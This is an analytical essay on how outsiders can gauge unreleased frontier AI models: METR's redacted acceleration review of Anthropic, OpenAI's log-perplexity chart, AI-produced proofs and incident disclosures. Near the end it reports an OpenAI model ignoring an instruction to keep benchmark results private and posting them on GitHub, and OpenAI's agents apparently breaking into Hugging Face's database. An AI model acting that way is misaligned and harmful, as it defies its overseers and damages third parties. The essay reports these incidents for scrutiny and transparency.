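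Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The intervals are so wide that "rule out" may be too strong, though the new data points do count against a single jump.

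A trend drawn from released models therefore shows an acceleration late, and for a while it can't show whether the acceleration will last. But the two estimates are close: METR's is 1.9 times the old pace, and Anthropic's was already 1.7 times, which is well within METR's confidence interval. Over a year, the difference amounts to about 2.4 months of progress at the old pace. That is far less than if internal models improved at double speed while released models kept to the old pace.

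Outsiders could not have calculated the 1.7 themselves, however, because Anthropic used its own index. Epoch's public record has risen faster since June, at roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times the earlier trend. This is compatible with METR's finding but rests on only a few releases. Published estimates of the acceleration have also changed quickly, from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.9 about six weeks later.

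### Where the acceleration came from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may well have trained each model with more compute than the last, but the rate of growth did not increase. METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. At 80%, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the company's old pace, and without AI the company would be moving at roughly 1.2 times that pace. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

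The evidence about AI's contribution is weaker than the evidence about compute. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's extra output doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, the median reported change in the value of their work was much smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. The company's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them, while people still directed the research.

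The finding about compute means that an outsider who tracked Anthropic's training compute perfectly by counting chips, and assumed that progress kept its old relation to compute, would have missed the acceleration. The finding also supports the premise of Stix and colleagues that a speed-up from internal AI could come mainly from software. But it covers only training compute. Running AI agents and testing research ideas also use computing power, and growth in either might still be visible from outside.

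METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't judge it for themselves.

### The dispute over redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR writes at the top of the page that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what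 they covered. These terms were better for readers than those of the spring exercise, when METR used its discretion about which deletions to mention, although far more evidence was missing this time.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He called this a tradeoff and said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

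The roadmap argument is reasonable up to a point. If Anthropic has found methods that double the pace of progress, a detailed description of them would be valuable to every competitor. However, Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same deletions, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed more than safety required. The argument also applies much less to confidential review than to publication. A second evaluator or a legislature could read the full 100 pages without giving anything to rivals, and thezvi suggests that the US Congress should demand them. But sharing the pages would also give thieves more targets. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR itself earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either.

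### Capability or METR's judgement?

The November report gives the growth rate of Anthropic's models on a named index, with its interval, which readers can compare with the figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card. It also shows that at least three further models existed and roughly when each finished training. It doesn't give a level of capability that readers can compare with anything else. Scores on Anthropic's index don't carry over to Epoch's, so a reader who accepts that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast may still be unable to compare Model 4 with OpenAI's latest release.

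Readers depend mostly on METR's judgement for the share due to AI and the absence of bottlenecks. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. There is still some reason to trust that judgement. By thezvi's account, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have simply confirmed its expectations. METR also had little to gain from flattering Anthropic here, although it needs the company's goodwill if it wants access again.

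A companion review gives rare evidence of how much outsiders miss when they read only the public version of a report. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

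The public sentence was not clearly false, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 when the company's best guess was close to 2. The difference also mattered for safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside review can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) issued an updated review in May and expected Anthropic to revise its public text along the same lines.

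### What one developer reveals about the others

Neither exercise measured concentration. The spring one came closest, because METR had access to the best internal models of four leading developers at about the same time and could have estimated the true gaps between the developers, which public rankings can't do. METR writes that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Companies would presumably be less willing to take part in an exercise that might publicly place them last. So METR may know more about the concentration of frontier capability than any other outsider, but its access depends partly on not publishing what it knows.

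The November report covers only Anthropic's speed, and a company can double its speed without increasing its lead if its rivals do the same. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months. Over that year, a rival still at the old pace would fall 11 months further behind, a rival at 1.4 times that pace would fall 6 months further behind, and a rival at 1.9 times would fall no further behind. METR's data on Anthropic can't show which of these is happening.

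When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also had access to Anthropic's unreleased models but, for this exercise, no comparable access to other developers' models. If OpenAI or Google had stronger models in-house, the 1.4 would understate how fast they were improving.

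The released models don't show Anthropic far ahead. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and by August 2026 the two companies were statistically tied, which looks more like Anthropic catching up than pulling ahead. If Anthropic does have a large lead, it must be in unreleased models, and OpenAI has those too.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, during METR's time at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. As part of its commitment to "pacing the frontier", Anthropic promised to take in embedded third-party evaluators, who would work within the company. McCandlish said that METR's November assessment began well before this promise and is separate from it, though he cited it as an example of why such evaluators are a good idea. In his statement, he didn't name any embedded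 evaluators, give a date for their arrival or say what they will be free to publish.

A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in a project published in March. In October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A permanent evaluator would have an advantage over these short placements and the eleven-week assessment because it could track scores over time and notice if a company stopped sharing them. But the company would still control its access. Unless the terms let the evaluator report a withdrawal of access and publish at least a few agreed measurements, it could know the size of the hidden gap every week without the public learning it.

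METR tentatively plans to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. It wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

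## OpenAI's publication of its internal perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, seventeen days after METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI published a measurement of its own models without any outsider having negotiated for it. The essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. AI companies usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times.

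### How log-perplexity works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of documents. This produces a base model, which developers then train further in post-training, for example to follow instructions or reason through problems. Log-perplexity measures only the base model.

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, short runs of characters that are often common words. For example, the GPT-5 tokenizer turns " the token" into two tokens, numbered 290 and 6602 (Pickled ML, *Finding Optimal Tokenizers*, 2026).

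At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Averaging this over all N tokens of the test text gives

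L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

L is called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, so most of the loss comes from the third token. Their mean, L, is 1.03, which gives a perplexity of 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

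The test requires held-out data, which is text the model has not trained on, because a model can memorise what it has seen. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code. It has used its codebase this way for years. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss on internal code from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power.

### The published figures

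GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began resolving open mathematics problems scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so a model in that range would typically give the right token a probability of about 50%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

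The chart runs up to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, and one internal model. thezvi reads it as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the internal model. So OpenAI seems to have already had a better base model than the one it had just released. But base models are unfinished, and the internal one may still have needed months of post-training before it was more useful to OpenAI's staff than GPT-6.2.

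### Seven times faster than what?

Two days later METR published an analysis of the chart, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven depends heavily on the slow period. At 0.022 a year, three or four years of progress comes to between 0.07 and 0.09, roughly the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same as GPT-4. Over the whole four years, log-perplexity fell from 0.99 to 0.76, an average of about 0.06 a year, and the recent pace is two to three times that.

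In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the bend has a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman had described Spud, the base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2, or an internal model with the same pretraining, resolved a well-known mathematics problem, which would put it five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that large training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for another. It could therefore have applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

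OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The chart is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. At Anthropic, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, so the two companies may have sped up in the same year for different reasons.

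Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. That would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, which dates alone can't do. Log-perplexity reflects both, which is an advantage for outsiders over counting chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, considers log-perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

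### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

One possible explanation is a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually makes tokens longer and so harder to predict. If tokens became 5% longer on this code and OpenAI made no correction, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.956 instead of 0.91. The figures would then understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and overstate the later acceleration. But this can't explain the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

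The chart's dates may also introduce error. It places released models at their release dates, but GPT-4 was finished about six months before it came out. If OpenAI now releases models sooner after training, the recent points are too close together and the line through them is too steep.

The choice of test text matters too. A developer that puts more code into its training data will get a better score on code without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Pachocki partly acknowledges this, writing that code prediction is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. Copies or later versions of the test files may also have slipped into the training data of newer models. OpenAI's staff can look for such copies, but outsiders can't, because the code is secret. No outsider is known to have checked any of the figures.

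### The limits of the measure

The largest omission from the perplexity figures is post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities, but GPT-5.2 is far more capable. It scores about 155 on Epoch's index, 25 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a later and stronger model than GPT-4. By Epoch's rough conversion, 25 points is five doublings of the length of task a model can complete, or a factor of 32. An outsider who had only the perplexity chart would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without improving their perplexity.

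He also accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers make the related point that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can be good at predicting what people write even when what they write is false.

Pachocki replies that new abilities keep appearing as perplexity falls, and that perplexity remains useful after benchmarks stop being informative. He ties fluent conversation to GPT-3.5's score, productive step-by-step reasoning to GPT-4's, and advances in cybersecurity and mathematics to scores below 0.8. But he matched abilities to scores after the fact, and says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi adds that correlation is a weak argument here, because everything about AI models has been improving over time. A drop to 0.69 would give outsiders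 a reason to test the model thoroughly, but it wouldn't show which abilities to test for.

The last item on Pachocki's list of limits is the unknown floor. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, so no model can predict code perfectly. The scaling law in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a term for this:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the floor, the loss that would remain however large C became. How much progress the published figures show depends heavily on c. If c were 0.6, GPT-4 would have been 0.31 above the floor and the 0.76 model would be 0.16 above it, so OpenAI would have removed about half of the avoidable loss. If c were 0.3, OpenAI would have removed only about a quarter. Both values are invented, and Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the true one. He expects perplexity to improve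 more slowly near the floor, but each small improvement to correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, outsiders could mistake a flattening curve for a stall in capability.

### Microsoft's figure

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, replied within about a week. He reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in what he described as the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test data. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data "a special case". Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes the relationship behind it: Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and its main cloud partner, and has a licence to its models and products until 2032.

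The two figures give some evidence of how concentrated AI capability is. Microsoft pretrained the model in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia chips over 38 days. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so Microsoft's base model was a few months behind a comparable OpenAI product, and further behind OpenAI's internal work. Converting the log-perplexity gap of 0.059 (0.819 versus 0.76) into time requires a rate of progress, and the result depends on the period used to measure that rate. The gap is four and a half months at OpenAI's pace since February and 2.7 years at its earlier pace.

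Other developers may not have been able to do the same, because Microsoft's licence may have given it methods that a company starting from scratch would lack. The figure also does not show that Microsoft can turn its base model into a product as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, since post-training was still under way in mid-October.

### Converting to bits per byte

Most developers use different tokenizers, so their scores per token are not comparable. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, one character in most code, so its size doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

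Raschka explains the chart's figures with natural logarithms, which makes the unit the nat. Dividing nats by ln 2, or 0.693, gives bits, and dividing again by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte:

bits per byte = L / (0.693 × bytes per token)

MAI-2 Base's score of 0.819 nats per token equals 1.18 bits per token. That is 0.30 bits per byte at 4 bytes per token, or 0.34 at 3.5. Both token lengths are illustrative, because the true figure depends on the tokenizer and the code. The table applies the same two lengths to the other scores, as though every model used the same tokenizer.

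| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per byte, 4-byte tokens | Bits per byte, 3.5-byte tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Model that resolved mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Pachocki's expected range | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.25 | 0.28–0.29 |

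Converting losses to bits per byte can reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer reports a loss of 0.76 nats per token with 3.5-byte tokens, and another reports 0.819 with 4-byte tokens. The first developer's loss is lower per token but higher per byte, at 0.31 bits compared with 0.30 for the second.

Pachocki's description of pretraining as "training a compressor" is also easier to understand in terms of bits per byte. A program that used a model's predictions to encode a plain text file at 0.30 bits per byte, instead of the usual 8, would shrink it to under 4% of its original size, not counting the model itself.

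### A shared test run by a third party

Bits per byte removes the tokenizer problem, but developers would still be using different test texts and scoring their own models. An independent organisation could write or collect new text in several fields, keep it secret, and score every developer's best base model on it, including unreleased models.

For open-weight models, the tester could download and run them. Microsoft has already compared its base model with one of DeepSeek's and, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, claims to have pretrained its own 4 to 12 times as efficiently. For closed models, the tester would have to either send the text to the developer, which could then train on it, or run the model on secured machines at the developer's site. Either way, the tester would need fresh text fairly often and would depend on the developer to provide its best model.

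If developers cooperated, outsiders could rank base models that only their developers had used. They could measure the gap between two developers in bits per byte and repeat the tests to see whether it was growing. They could also detect a jump in pretraining before any product came out, which public rankings can't do. They still couldn't tell whose finished systems were more capable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would score nearly the same on such a test, so a developer with an ordinary base model and excellent post-training could be well ahead without the scores showing it. Outsiders would also need results on real tasks.

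Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach some concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He didn't specify a first limit or a date. Such an agreement would give a company near the limit a reason to make its score look worse than it was, or to put more of its effort into post-training, which the score doesn't reflect.

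### Disclosure by choice

OpenAI decided what to measure, on which data, and when to publish, and it published at a favourable time. A year earlier, the same chart would have shown little progress since GPT-4 apart from GPT-4.5. People outside the company were then arguing about whether pretraining had stopped working, but OpenAI kept the relevant numbers private. If a developer publishes only when its results look good, outsiders get a biased picture of progress even when the figures are accurate.

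Publishing also had a disadvantage for OpenAI because, as Pachocki writes, it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests two benefits that he doesn't mention: it keeps OpenAI in the news, and it makes the company's preferred measure the one others have to respond to. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it would make the absence of a later update hard to interpret, since OpenAI has no obligation to provide one.

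By 30 November, Microsoft was the only other developer known to have published a figure. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report already contains equivalent scores for Anthropic, though he says he has no private information. Calvin argues that OpenAI's decision shows the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, but a company whose curve looks worse, or whose methods are easier to guess from it, could lose more by publishing. Anthropic may also have been holding back because of securities law after its share sale. thezvi thinks neither company needs to wait for a shared test set, because the most useful thing at first is each developer's own progress over time, which it can measure on its own data.

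## Proofs and security incidents as evidence of unreleased models

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Outsiders couldn't use the model, but they could learn something about it by reading its argument. Six months later, OpenAI published a log-perplexity of 0.76 for the model that began resolving open mathematics problems. OpenAI chose to announce the disproof, but other effects become public because something has gone wrong. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

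### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model". The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results, which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of problems solved is probably closer to 372 than 722. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

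OpenAI reported that its unreleased model produced the math results with little human help. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, says nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. Work on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture didn't follow the standard procedure, and people edited the zeta write-up for readability. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

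It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some were very specialised or ran against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the model did choose, the 4,000 problems may be skewed towards ones it had some chance of solving.

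OpenAI also published versions of many results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and by late November about 42% of the main results had one. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day of release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Three in 722 is a tiny share, but it includes only errors found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

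Outsiders could at least read these manuscripts. In September, OpenAI had said only that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. There is reason for caution, because in October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems when it had only found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

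### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The employee who prompted it was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. Two mathematicians on Anthropic's staff validated the resulting paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof of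 the hypothesis.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, one of those two staff mathematicians, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". He said the method also settles a generalised version of the hypothesis and that he expected it to reach a further extension with more time. He used an internal version of the model, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He published 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

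A day later, the volunteer communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds, and the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize.

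Matching the code to the claim matters because a valid Lean proof can differ from its accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

The division of labour between Alpöge and Claude is much less certain than the theorem. Alpöge wrote, in an account quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), that he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the most surprising step. He added that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

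Lean can't check any of this, because it accepts a correct proof whoever wrote it. The length of the code gives some independent evidence. Over Alpöge's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November, the code averages roughly 400,000 lines a day, so software must have written nearly all of it. But the line count doesn't show which model wrote the code or who had the ideas.

The theorem may also be a less reliable measure of AI capability than its fame suggests. On the same day, news broke that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, had drafted a 900-page proof after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps. If Masullo's approach holds up, one person could prove the theorem unaided, though far more slowly.

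### Why each result is only a lower bound

A correct proof gives a lower bound on the combined capability of the model, people and computing power that produced it. For the October manuscripts, this is close to a bound on the model alone, if the prompts contained few hints. For the Riemann proof, it is a bound on Claude together with an expert who had been planning for the problem since he was a student.

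Lower bounds can go out of date quickly. In August, public evidence showed that Claude could improve a partial result, and by late November Claude had helped prove the whole hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the change came from a better model and how much from Alpöge's guidance.

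A list of successes also gives little information about how often a model fails. Suppose one model is given 4,000 hard problems and solves 1% of them, while another is given 400 and solves 10%. Each produces 40 proofs, and a reader who sees only the proofs can't tell which model has the higher success rate. When OpenAI announced ten results from a pre-release version of Astra in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success.

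The October release is better in this respect. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this isn't quite a success rate. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the 9% leaves out correct but minor answers. It may also include wrong ones. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model couldn't solve. Outsiders could then see which kinds of mathematics the model fails at.

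A small test can be more informative if outsiders choose the problems. In February, mathematicians set ten research-level problems for the First Proof challenge, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all of them. At least five of the answers were probably right, and experts first thought another was correct but later changed their minds. These results come from a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, so they deserve some caution. Still, they suggest that the model solved about half of a set that OpenAI didn't pick.

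Time estimates have the same problem as failure rates, because the three-hour average covers only the published results. If every attempt took three hours, the 4,000 problems would have needed 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Prominent problems can take far more resources. OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on Navier-Stokes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such a result may reflect how much a company was willing to spend as well as how good its model is.

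To estimate how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, outsiders would also need to know whether a released model could have done the same work. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi noted that the August results didn't show how far Astra was ahead of the models then on sale. Once OpenAI had released Astra, people could test it and older models on the same problems, but by then the solutions were online, where a model could find them.

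Comparing companies is even harder. One of the October manuscripts reportedly shows that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis lowers that limit to 1/2, so Alpöge's theorem is much stronger. But the two results involved different amounts of human guidance and probably different amounts of computing. Either could account for the difference, so the stronger theorem doesn't show that Anthropic's internal model was ahead of OpenAI's.

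### What developers choose to show

Readers of the October manuscripts saw only the few hundred successes from thousands of attempts, which makes the model look more reliable at mathematics than it is. Descriptions of the results can add to this impression. OpenAI said that no one had made progress on the main result of the ten August problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

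Selective publication can make a model look weaker outside mathematics than it is. Developers can readily publicize mathematical results because outsiders can check a proof, and most proofs are harmless and of little commercial use to a rival. A demonstration that a model can run AI experiments or design a pathogen would be more dangerous and more useful to a rival, so a developer has good reasons to keep it private. Outsiders also can't safely assume that a model is as strong in other fields as it is in mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding.

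Selective disclosure also affects what outsiders learn about a single model. The model behind OpenAI's celebrated mathematics result in May had also ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after publicising the mathematics result without mentioning misalignment.

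### The Hugging Face disclosure

Hugging Face was broken into between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It told the public the next day. In a statement quoted by Transformer, OpenAI said the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published fuller reports on 26 August.

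GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on general release on 9 July, so within two weeks outsiders knew that OpenAI had a better model. They can tell from the statement which model is stronger, but not by how much. Both models took part in the break-in, so it also doesn't show what the stronger one could have done alone.

Outsiders learned of these events after very different delays:

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | From whom | Delay |
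|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model posts benchmark results on GitHub | By about 11 May | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 10 weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 days |
| Unreleased model's part in the break-in | 11–13 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 8 days |
| Discovery of the Riemann proof | 15 November | 20 November | Alpöge | 5 days |

The delay was shortest for the one event that a victim could report. The delay for the October mathematics is unknown because OpenAI hasn't dated the individual results, though some probably existed by its September announcement. As with release lags, outsiders are least likely to know about the longest delays.

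### Would a secretive developer leave a trace?

A developer that wanted to stay unnoticed could keep its proofs secret, but it would have to restrain its staff, and mathematicians want credit for their discoveries. Alpöge waited to publish until the day after Anthropic's shares began trading because, he wrote, "there was a constraint to respect". He took sole responsibility for feeling that he couldn't wait any longer. A company that withholds a proof also risks somebody else announcing it first. OpenAI said it took on Navier-Stokes after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. These pressures to publish are strongest for famous problems, and they would do little to expose a model that a company used only to improve its own software.

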